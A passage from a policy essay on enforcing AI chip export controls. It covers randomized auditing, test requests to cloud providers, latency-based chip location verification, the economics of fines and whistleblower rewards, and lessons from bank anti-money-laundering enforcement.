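The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Engineers took measurements at these plants too, so the researchers could see how far off the ordinary audits were.

The ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke, when the true share was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Real emissions don't cluster like that, so many of the auditors had probably made up a number that would pass.

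Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both arrangements in the same period reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. The improvement therefore came from how auditors were hired and paid, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. By the end, their emissions were lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical gap between one plant and the average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. An accurate report put these at the greatest risk, because the regulator could close plants and tended to reserve that penalty for the worst violations.

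The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-measurement, because the researchers introduced them together. An agency that copied only the central payment might see much less improvement. The experiment also lasted only two years. A plant that expects a different auditor each year has little time to win one over, but the plants and auditors in a city might eventually collude as a group.

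### Auditing data centres and chips

Central payment of auditors would be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. A regulator could pay them from a pool funded by a small levy on each advanced chip sold. Cloud providers and chip sellers would still bear the cost, but none of them could stop paying an auditor who found a problem.

Random assignment requires a supply of qualified auditors, and for chip exports there isn't one yet. No accreditation exists for outside auditors in this field, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Large accounting firms could learn the work quickly, but many also sell other services to cloud companies. A regulator might begin with a handful of approved firms, exclude any that have other business with the company in question, and pick randomly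 from the rest. Auditors of AI developers face a similar shortage.

Re-measurement may actually work better for customer records than for smoke. A chimney's emissions change from one day to the next, so two honest readings can differ. A customer's file stays the same, and a second auditor who opens it should find the same owner, the same contract and the same number of chips. Suppose a second auditor rechecks one file in five, chosen at random, and the first auditor has falsified ten. The chance that the second opens at least one of those ten is:

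1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

That would deter most auditors, as long as they lose their accreditation for a false report. But it works only for checking facts. If auditors must judge whether a customer's stated purpose is plausible, two honest auditors may disagree. Paying them to agree, as in the second year in Gujarat, would encourage each to give the answer they expected from the other.

Auditors also need a way to find customers who are missing from the files. They can compare the computing time available with the time used by the customers on file. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the customers on file account for 5 million of those hours, the auditor can ask who used the other 2.2 million. The operator may reply that the chips were idle for those hours, but idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so the auditor can check that answer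 against the electricity bill.

An audit of chip exports has to establish whether the chips are in the building. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of a site's chips are missing and an inspector asks to see 60 picked at random by serial number, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to ask for about 300 chips to have the same chance.

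This calculation assumes that the chips on display are the right ones. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research institute BISI, warns that operators can deceive inspectors on site. Giving short notice and letting the inspector choose which racks to open both make this harder. Avellar also considers video inspections, which save travel but let the operator's staff hold the camera. Even a perfect inspection shows only where the chips were that day, and an operator could ship them elsewhere later.

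In Gujarat, accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour because a regulator with real powers read them. The same auditors would achieve less at a foreign data centre that needed no more chips and so had little to fear from BIS.

### The Global Shell Games experiment

A test request shows what a company does when it thinks a real customer is asking, whereas an auditor sees what the company has written down.

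The largest experiment of this kind concerned company-formation agents, which set up companies for clients for a fee. Some of those companies are shell companies, which have no business of their own. A shell company whose real owner nobody can trace is useful for hiding bribes or laundering money. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014), governments bound by the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, have promised since 2003 to ensure timely access to information on who owns such companies. Jason Sharman, who wrote the post, explains that he and two colleagues were frustrated by how poorly anyone measured whether these policies worked, so they decided to approach the agents directly.

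*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2012) draws on more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. Some of these invented clients came from rich, stable countries and presented little risk. Others looked like corrupt officials or people raising money for terrorism. The researchers also varied the wording at random, so that some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others offered to pay extra.

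An agent passed the test by asking for a certified copy of an identity document. About 52% of replies asked for one, and 22% asked for no photo identification at all.

A criminal needs only one careless agent, so average compliance matters less than the number of emails it takes to find one. If 22% of the agents who reply don't ask for photo identification, a criminal who receives ten replies has a 92% chance of finding at least one such agent. A duty to check customers can therefore fail even if most companies obey it. The same would be true of small cloud contracts, because many providers can supply them.

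Reminding agents of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Penalties may still work, because the warning came from a would-be client who wanted to get round the rules, which gave agents no reason to think the authorities were watching. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that agents in tax havens became more careful when an email mentioned penalties. The mention may have had more effect there because the authorities in these places had been under international pressure for years.

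Agents in tax havens were also more compliant than those in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which had done much to promote the rules. Anyone judging compliance by a country's reputation or the quality of its laws would have expected the opposite.

*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014), a summary of the work for a political science journal, reports that offers to pay a premium had a clearer effect, reducing compliance. Signs of corruption made agents less likely to reply but also lowered compliance, which the researchers found alarming. Some agents seem to have avoided a client who looked corrupt, while others were willing to ask fewer questions.

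The researchers coded what agents wrote in emails, but some agents who asked for nothing at first might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. An agent who didn't reply may have been refusing a suspicious client or may have been busy. The experiment therefore measures how agents respond to an enquiry, and they are likely to check clients somewhat more carefully before signing.

Repeating such a test can show whether a reform has worked. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) combines a repeat of the experiment with a record of how countries changed their rules between 1990 and 2015. A country can then compare the law it passed with what its agents do.

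In 2024, researchers tested companies that make DNA to order and found that nearly all of them filled requests that proper screening should have stopped.

### Test requests to cloud providers and chip sellers

A regulator could use the same method on companies that rent out or sell chips. To check compliance with the November rule, for example, a tester might ask a data centre in Malaysia for 1,000 H100s, which is above the 12 million TPP threshold. The fictitious customer would be a Singaporean company with a parent in Shenzhen. The tester would name the parent openly in one version, leave it to be found in the Singaporean company register in another, and place a second company between the two in a third. The results would show how far the data centre traces a customer's ownership before it agrees.

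A tester could also pose as a data centre buying chips and leave the questions about its customers blank. This would show whether sellers treat the missing answers as a red flag, as the rule requires. In another version, the tester would answer the questions but include a company from a restricted country among the customers.

Repeating some requests with an offer to pay above the market price would be particularly useful. If checks weaken as the price rises, as they did among company-formation agents, the regulator knows it needs a larger penalty.

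The number of tests affects what a good result means. If a provider lets through one bad customer in ten, it has about a 4% chance of passing 30 independent tests. Passing all 30 is good evidence that the provider fails less than a tenth of the time, but it doesn't show that the provider never fails. There were so many company-formation agents that a few emails to each gave a clear picture of the industry. Only a few cloud providers can host very large training runs, so each would need many tests, and their sales staff might start to recognise the tests.

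Large contracts are also hard to fake. A customer who wants 5,000 chips will normally have investors, engineers and a history, and the provider will negotiate for weeks. If a small fake company suddenly asks for that many, the provider may refuse for commercial reasons unrelated to safety. The regulator could partly solve this by recruiting a real company to make the request, but few companies would volunteer because it would annoy their suppliers.

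A tester also can't impersonate OpenAI or Anthropic, so test requests can't show how a cloud provider treats a well-known developer it partly owns. The conflict of interest is greatest in that case, and a regulator has to rely on audits of the provider's records, including any log of warning signs and responses.

A government would also need clear legal authority for its staff to create false companies and sign misleading applications. It would be sensible to use the first round of tests to help companies correct their mistakes, and to fine only those that failed again.

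### How a chip can prove where it is

Audits and test requests examine what people do, whereas location verification uses evidence from the hardware to check that a chip is where its owner says it is.

It begins with attestation, in which a chip proves its identity to a distant computer. Each chip contains a secret number, its private key, and the manufacturer keeps a matching public key that can confirm the chip's answers without revealing the secret. *Transformer's Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald of IAPS, who explains that modern AI chips already have this feature. The check then works as follows:

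1. A trusted server at a known place, known as a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip uses its private key to sign the number and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark uses the public key to confirm that the right chip signed it.
4. The landmark measures how long the reply took and works out how far away the chip could be.

The random number is different each time, so nobody can reuse an earlier reply. Attestation can also cover a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, so that the landmark can detect changes to the firmware.

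The distance follows from the speed of the signal. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, signals travel over the internet at about two-thirds of the speed of light. That is about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond). The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

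Suppose a company has declared that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away, receives its reply after 6 milliseconds:

(6 ÷ 2) × 200 = 600 km

Hainan, the island province in the far south of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in Hainan. Even if the signal had travelled at the full speed of light, the chip could be at most 900 km from Singapore.

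The chip is probably much closer than 600 km, because cables rarely run straight, equipment along the route adds delays, and the chip takes time to sign the number. These delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is.

Now suppose the reply takes 30 milliseconds. The chip could then be anywhere within 3,000 km, a range that includes Kuala Lumpur but also Hainan and Shenzhen. A smuggler may have moved the chip, or the network may have been slow. The check hasn't confirmed the declared location, but it also hasn't shown that the chip is in China. The regulator would repeat the check, and if the replies stayed slow, it would have a reason to send an inspector.

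Using several landmarks narrows the estimate, since the chip must be within the maximum distance of each one. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a system of reference servers around the world, which it compares to Apple's service for finding lost devices. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) says that tampering tends to produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, because an owner can delay a reply but can't speed up the signal.

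*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical proposal that draws on interviews with seven professors, gives a median location error of less than 100 km. That is accurate enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, but it could be too coarse near a border. Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 km from China, and half of all estimates would be off by more than the median error.

Satellite positioning is more precise in the open, but Transformer points out that its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which has the same title as the technical proposal, likewise finds that timed replies are harder to falsify than satellite signals, though much less precise.

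Transformer reports that engineers successfully demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s, using ordinary servers rented from Google. Two people told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. That is an easier case, though, because Google has no reason to falsify the location of chips it is tracking for itself.

### What a location check misses

A chip can be where its owner declared it and still be used by a company that isn't allowed to buy it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a 2025 commentary, makes this objection to location tracking, and it has become more serious since then. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that want to avoid the controls on physical chips. ChinaTalk's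 *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* (2026) estimates that rented cloud computing supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute.

A location check would therefore do little to enforce the remote-access part of the November rule. When a Chinese company rents chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, the chips stay in Johor, and the landmark confirms that they are there. The check is still useful because it establishes how many chips the site has, which an auditor can compare with the chip-hours billed to each customer.

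The check also can't turn off a chip that has gone missing. Engineers could design a chip to stop working outside approved countries, but that mechanism is different and more controversial. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill of that name, quotes a passage saying the bill doesn't require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", meaning a way to disable chips remotely or confine them to an area. If a chip turns up in Shenzhen, the regulator learns that somebody diverted it and can refuse that buyer more chips, but it doesn't get the chip back.

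Chips don't reply to timed checks when they aren't running. Avellar notes that these checks reveal little while chips are in shipping or storage, which is when smugglers often act. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels them and sends them on to China, and the company then disappears. A regulator could require each chip to report within, say, 60 days of delivery. A missing report would be suspicious, but an honest buyer whose building wasn't finished would also miss the deadline.

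The weakest technical point is the private key. If someone copied it out of a chip, another machine near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead, and their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Those tests don't show how well it would distinguish among hundreds of thousands of chips, or whether it would still recognise a chip that has aged for three years.

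A smuggler who only wants to resell a few dozen chips may lack the skill to attack the keys, but a well-funded organisation with thousands of smuggled chips would have both the skill and the motive. A system that works well against small smugglers could therefore give false confidence about large ones. Occasional physical inspections at sites that pass the timed check would help reveal such attacks.

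### Cost and cooperation

Location checks are fairly cheap to set up and cost very little to repeat. IAPS estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a larger IAPS estimate for the landmarks of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates can't describe the same system, though renting existing servers, as in the H100 demonstration, might explain part of the gap. Even $12.5 million is small beside the value of the chips, since it would buy only a little over 400 H100s at roughly $30,000 each.

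Every inspection costs money because trained people have to travel to the site. In September 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the costs and benefits of timed location checks and physical inspections, which they judged the two best ways to verify where AI chips are. They found the timed checks more cost-effective, but concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections.

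The finding is plausible. A landmark can test every connected chip at a site every day, while an inspector sees a sample of them once or twice a year. Transformer describes BIS as having extremely constrained resources, so it needs to choose carefully where to send its inspectors, and failed location checks would give it a list of places to inspect. But CSET only compared two ways of finding chips. An auditor with access to customer files may be worth the expense for finding out who rents them.

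| | Audits and inspections | Test requests | Location checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | High for each visit | Low for small requests, high for realistic large ones | Fairly low to set up, very low for each check |
| Best at finding | Gaps in customer records and missing chips | Sellers and providers that skip checks | Chips that have left their declared location |
| Likely to miss | What a company hides well, or moves after the visit | Favours to large, well-known customers | Remote users, chips in storage, copied keys |
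| Cooperation needed | Access to buildings and records | None from the company under test | Keys from the chip designer and a connection from the owner |

Test requests need the least cooperation, since the company doesn't know it is taking part. Auditors need the company to let them in and provide the right files, so a rule that relies on audits should treat a refusal of access as a failed audit. Otherwise, the companies with the most to hide would refuse to be audited.

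According to the technical proposal, location checks need the chip designer's help because the designer holds the information that identifies each chip. For the most widely used AI chips, that designer is Nvidia, which loses sales if the checks work. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia's optional tracking software, which customers install themselves, times replies from servers that Nvidia runs. A regulator that received only Nvidia's summary of the results would still have to take the company's word for them.

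The Center for AI Safety Action Fund counts it as an advantage of the bill that companies, not the government, would hold the location data. That should reassure customers who fear American surveillance, and IAPS similarly describes location verification as a way for owners to prove their claims, not as covert monitoring. But someone then has to check whether the companies report what they find. A regulator could ask the designer for the public keys, which reveal no customer secrets, and have an independent body run the landmarks. The regulator would also need a register of who owns each chip and where it should be, since a landmark can estimate a chip's location but can't determine whether the chip is allowed there. The designer would still have to supply genuine keys and working firmware, but outside engineers can test both on a sample of chips bought through ordinary channels.

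## Making compliance worth more than resistance

Audits, test requests and location checks raise the chance that a regulator will catch a company breaking a rule. Whether the company then obeys also depends on what it gains from the violation and what it would lose. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, made this weighing the basis of the economics of law enforcement. For a profit-seeking partner that has to check its customers, the reasoning gives a simple condition. The partner will comply if:

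profit from forbidden business + cost of checking < chance of being caught × total loss if caught + value of privileges that depend on compliance

The profit is how much more the forbidden customer brings in than the next-best lawful customer would. The cost of checking includes staff, delays and honest customers who leave. Being caught means the regulator finds the violation, can prove it and acts on it. The total loss includes fines, legal costs, cancelled contracts and lost future sales.

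Privileges are benefits, such as faster licences, that a company gets only after showing that it complies. A benefit that the company could keep until somebody caught it cheating counts as part of the total loss instead.

### A neocloud's calculation

Suppose a neocloud outside the United States has a $200 million contract with a customer it may not serve without a licence. The contract would earn it $40 million in profit, and checking customers properly would cost $2 million. If the company has no privileges at stake, compliance is worth more only when the chance of being caught times the resulting loss exceeds $42 million. The loss must be more than $420 million if the chance is 10%, or more than $84 million if it is 50%.

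The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section caps the civil fine for each export-control violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Adjustments for inflation had raised the first figure to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* explains that this figure still applied in 2026 because a government shutdown had interrupted the price statistics used to update it.

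Twice the value of this contract is $400 million. That is $20 million too little if the chance of detection is 10%, and nearly five times what is needed if the chance is 50%. The break-even chance of detection is 10.5%.

The maximum fine could be less than $420 million, because the law doubles the value of the transaction behind the violation, and that transaction may not be the cloud contract. The November rule controls the chips rather than their rental. If BIS based the fine on chips that had cost the neocloud $120 million, the maximum would be $240 million, and the neocloud would expect to profit from the violation unless the chance of detection exceeded 17.5%. BIS can charge several violations in one case, each with its own maximum, but a missing record may have no transaction value to double. The maximum for each violation would then be $374,474, and it would take 1,122 violations to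 reach $420 million.

Market conditions matter as much as the law. If chips are scarce and the neocloud could earn $35 million by renting them to a lawful customer, it gains only $5 million more by renting to the forbidden one. If the loss has a 10% chance of occurring, the amount needed to make compliance worth more then drops from $420 million to $70 million.

A company also can't lose more than it owns. If the neocloud's assets are worth $150 million, a fine of $420 million hurts its shareholders no more than a fine of $150 million, since either would bankrupt it. The only way to deter such a company with fines is to raise the chance of detection, in this case above 28%.

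### What recent fines would deter

Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, shipped machines to China through South Korea in 2021 and 2022 without the licence it needed. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, which was the most the law allowed and the second-highest penalty in BIS's history, according to BIS (2026). In June the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36.2 million for selling sensors and car software to Huawei. Bosch had reported itself, and BIS (2026) credited it for doing so. Manufacturing Dive describes an older and much milder case in which the chipmaker GlobalFoundries also reported itself.

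The last column of the table gives the chance of being caught above which the sales would no longer have been worth making, assuming each company made a 20% profit on them.

| Company | Unlicensed shipments | Penalty | Penalty as a share of shipments | Break-even chance of being caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | 10% |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% | 40% |
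| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% | None is high enough |

A fine like the one for GlobalFoundries would not deter a company from breaking the rule on purpose, even if BIS caught every violation. It may still be fair for a company that made a mistake and admitted it.

US law ties the maximum fine to the size of the sale, so the fine deters companies with low profit margins more than those with high ones. The maximum fine would deter a reseller that keeps 5 cents of each dollar in sales if the chance of detection were 2.5%, but for a chipmaker that keeps 70 cents, the chance would have to be 35%. A fine based on profit would deter them more evenly, though companies can disguise their profits more easily than their sales.

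Delay weakens fines further. Applied Materials paid its $252 million fine about four years after the last shipments. For a company that can earn 10% a year on its money, that is equivalent to paying about $172 million at the time of those shipments.

David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that fines under the export control law "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. A bill before the U.S. Congress would raise the maximum fine to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. For the neocloud, this would double the maximum fine to $800 million and halve the break-even chance to about 5%. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) approved the bill 44–0 on 22 April. The change was still pending in September, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration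 Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

BIS has meanwhile used its existing powers more. Penalties in its cases, including criminal fines and forfeitures, rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that too many businesses used to see export controls as "a cost of doing business", and that this had "changed dramatically". Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* also reports him saying that administrative penalties in 2026 had already doubled from the year before.

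These totals depend heavily on a few cases. The design-software company Cadence paid $95 million of the roughly $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025, and Applied Materials' settlement was more than double that year's total. Larger fines for a few companies don't show that the others are now more likely to be caught. The rise in indictments and arrests from 112 to 162 is better evidence of that, and hiring the 370 extra enforcement staff that the government has asked Congress to fund would be too.

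### Losing chips, or a job

For a company that plans to grow, losing access to American technology can be worse than any fine. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue a denial order, which bars a company from any transaction covered by US export regulations and makes it illegal for others to join it in an export transaction. To prevent an imminent violation, BIS can issue a temporary order, for up to 180 days at a time, without hearing from the company first. It issued 29 denial orders in fiscal year 2025.

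If the neocloud expects to earn $500 million over the coming years from machines it hasn't bought yet, a 10% chance of a permanent order costs it $50 million on average. Even without a fine, that is more than the $42 million. The order would have little effect on a company that needs no more chips.

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, shows how strong this penalty is and how hard it can be to keep in place. BIS issued a denial order against the company in April 2018 for breaking an earlier settlement, and within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the order in July after ZTE paid $1 billion, placed another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. Other large companies could reasonably conclude that the government would negotiate before letting them collapse.

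A supplier can cut off a customer on its own. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) recounts that in June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for possible export violations, on its "no sell" list. The government has not announced charges against Megaspeed or explained why Nvidia acted. A supplier can act faster than a court, but a customer cut off by mistake may have nowhere to appeal.

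Personal liability gives the people who make the decisions a reason to comply. Suppose a sales manager would earn a $300,000 commission on the forbidden contract. A 10% chance of losing $3 million in future salary would offset the commission, although $3 million would mean little to the company. Under the U.S. Code, someone who wilfully breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Legal 500. Applied Materials no longer employs the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments.

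### Paying people to report violations

A whistleblower reward raises the chance of detection by giving employees who report violations a share of the penalty. Employees may know that a customer's stated owner is a front long before an outside auditor suspects it.

The US tax authority paid Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million in 2012 for revealing how his former employer, the Swiss bank UBS, helped Americans hide money. He had served a prison sentence for his own part in it. Since 2022, people who report serious money laundering violations to the US Treasury have been entitled to between 10% and 30% of what the government collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million.

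The best evidence that rewards matter comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they could often claim part of the money recovered for the government, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs from those industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

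The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two US senators proposed in 2025, would offer a similar reward for reporting chip smuggling. If such a reward raised the neocloud's chance of being caught from 10% to 50%, a loss of $84 million would deter it as much as a loss of $420 million would at 10%. But the reward comes out of the fine, so an employee gets nothing if the fine can't be collected because the company is bankrupt or out of reach. An employee in Malaysia or the Emirates may also have no legal protection against dismissal. A programme for data centres abroad would need confidential reporting and a minimum payment that didn't depend on collecting the fine.

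### Safe harbours and leniency

Even careful checks sometimes miss a forbidden customer. If the partner faces the same fine whether it checked or not, it has less reason to check. A safe harbour solves this by protecting a company that made the required checks and acted on what it found. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 contains a similar protection. A company whose agent paid a bribe has a defence if it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

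Chip export rules offer a narrower incentive to comply. They presume that certain advanced chips need a licence, but a factory can overcome this presumption in several ways, for example if BIS has approved the chip's designer. BIS approves designers and packaging companies that apply, after a committee of officials reviews them. A factory therefore gets a clear answer by choosing an approved designer, but not by carefully investigating an unapproved one. Holland & Knight explain that the November 2026 rule narrowed these routes further.

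Outside such routes, good checks mostly reduce the penalty. In October 2026 Lambda Research, a small software company, agreed to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) reports that the penalty was higher because the company lacked written procedures and trained staff.

Leniency for companies that report themselves affects what they do after a violation. Bosch could have been fined about $145 million for its sales to Huawei, but it paid a quarter of that. On fines alone, a company in its position gains by confessing if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. Bosch also escaped prosecution. The Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* attributes this to the company's prompt disclosure, cooperation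 and improvements to its compliance work. The revised policy effectively requires prosecutors not to charge companies that take these steps unless there are aggravating circumstances, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First Declination* (2026).

Leniency weakens deterrence, because a company that can expect a discount has less to fear from breaking the rule. Bosch's penalty was still about three times the $11.4 million it had made on the sales, so it ended up worse off than if it had obeyed. A regulator should never discount a penalty so much that a company can profit by breaking the rule first and confessing later.

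The Bosch case also shows a limit of the condition, because Bosch seems to have misunderstood its duty. The Justice Department found that the company's trade staff were ill-equipped to give accurate guidance on the rule, and that Bosch missed several warnings from other companies. A larger fine would have helped only by persuading Bosch to hire better staff earlier. Free training might have achieved the same result for less money. CSIS observes that government training and outreach slowed as penalties rose.

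### Market access and subsidies

The reward for complying, the last term in the condition, has an advantage over fines because it doesn't depend on catching anyone. Suppose a regulator gave neoclouds earlier delivery of new chips if they passed an audit, and this was worth $45 million to one of them. That neocloud would comply even if it thought it had no chance of being caught, provided the auditors could tell real checks from false ones.

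In January 2026, BIS attached conditions of this kind to licences for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The buyer must screen remote users, and the seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. The seller must also show that the exports won't delay American orders. A company that wants the Chinese market therefore has to accept duties it might otherwise resist. The weakness is that the buyer, rather than the seller who earns the money, does much of the checking.

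Subsidies can also give companies a reason to comply. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered billions of dollars for building chip factories in the United States, on condition that recipients did not greatly expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The government can demand the money back from companies that break this condition. Once a company has spent its grant, however, the threat of repayment, like a fine, deters it less if it is unlikely to be caught. Paying in instalments, each after an inspection, gives the company more reason to comply.

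Rewards cost public money or weaken the control that a rule was meant to achieve. They also encourage companies to ask for payment before doing what the law could require, so rewards suit duties that go beyond the legal minimum.

### What happened when banks had to check

Governments have required banks to screen for criminal customers for far longer than anyone has asked cloud providers to. The US Bank Secrecy Act dates from 1970, and American banks must now check their customers and report suspected crimes.

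In December 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to pay $1.92 billion to settle US charges that included breaking this law. Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank. Its American subsidiary had rated its Mexican subsidiary as low risk despite clear warnings, and had failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from it.

The payment was a record but less than a tenth of HSBC's pre-tax profit for the year before. No HSBC executive went to prison. The Justice Department held back from prosecuting the bank, the most severe option it had, because it feared the consequences. The head of its criminal division explained that a prosecution would almost certainly have cost HSBC its US licence and could have destabilised the banking system. *Too Big to Jail*, a 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found that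 the department's leaders had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank.

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, broke the same law on a similar scale after HSBC's settlement. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Three money-laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, and one had given employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. From 2018 to 2024 the bank's automated system left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored. Managers had insisted on keeping budgets flat each year, including the budget for catching launderers. In terms of the condition, TD saved money on checking because it didn't expect the loss to be large.

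HSBC's fine evidently didn't deter TD enough. It may have deterred other banks, but we can't tell from two scandals how many banks improved without making the news.

The TD settlement did contain a better-designed penalty. A US regulator barred the bank's two American subsidiaries from growing their total assets beyond $434 billion. Such a cap hurts a bank every year until it fixes its compliance checks. The threat is believable because carrying it out doesn't put depositors or the financial system at risk. A regulator could similarly stop a cloud provider from adding chips while leaving its hospital and government customers connected.

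All this checking appears to recover little criminal money. *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011) estimates that governments seize or freeze less than 1% of laundered money, and probably around 0.2%. *Does Crime Still Pay?* (Europol, 2016) estimates that European authorities ultimately confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits. *Anti-money Laundering* (Pol, 2020) calculates that the policy takes less than 0.1% of criminal money and costs companies more than a hundred times what governments recover.

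Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, so all three figures are rough. They also leave out crimes that people never committed because laundering the proceeds had become harder. A bank's chance of being caught can also be much higher than the share of money seized. If each dirty transaction had a 0.2% chance of exposing the bank, a bank that handled a thousand would have an 86% chance of exposure. A cloud provider with one forbidden customer gives investigators far fewer chances to catch it, so a fine that deters a bank may not deter the provider.

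### Why large fines produce too many reports

A regulator that responds to such results by repeatedly raising the fine for each criminal a bank fails to report can make matters worse. Takáts (2011) explains why in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In his model, a bank monitors transactions without knowing for certain which are criminal, and decides which to report. The government investigates some of the reports and fines the bank for any unreported transaction that turns out to be criminal.

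A simplified version shows the problem. The bank files a report whenever:

chance that the transaction is criminal × fine > cost of filing

If filing a report costs $500 and the fine for missing a crime is $10,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 5% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and the bank reports even transactions that are almost certainly innocent. The government can't easily tell the strong suspicions from the weak ones. In the extreme case the bank reports everything, and the government can't use the reports to decide which transactions to investigate. The bank also has little reason to watch its customers carefully, since it will report them anyway.

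Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. With a $1 million fine, a fee of $49,500 would bring the threshold for reporting back to 5%. Regulators are unlikely to charge that much, and a high fee could discourage a small bank from reporting something serious. But the example shows that a bank needs some reason not to report as well as a reason to report.

He finds the American evidence consistent with the model. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. When the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed its members about their 2017 reports, the median bank had heard back from law enforcement on 4% of them. Banks want to file fewer reports, so the survey is not neutral, and investigators may search old reports years later without telling the bank. US law also encourages banks to file more, because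 it protects them from lawsuits over the reports they file but not from fines for failing to file.

The same could happen if cloud providers had to report any customer whose work seemed dangerous and faced a large fine for missing one. Basing the reporting trigger on the customer's invoice avoids most of the problem, because the government knows what each report means.

### Refusing lawful customers

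A company may drop doubtful customers instead of reporting them. Over-compliance, which bankers call de-risking, means going further than the law requires, often by dropping a whole group of lawful customers because a few might be criminals.

In 2013 Barclays told around 250 money-transfer companies in Britain that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent to their families in Somalia, where there were almost no ordinary banks. Barclays did not accuse Dahabshiil of a crime. A court order kept the account open for some months, and the two sides later agreed to end their relationship in an orderly way.

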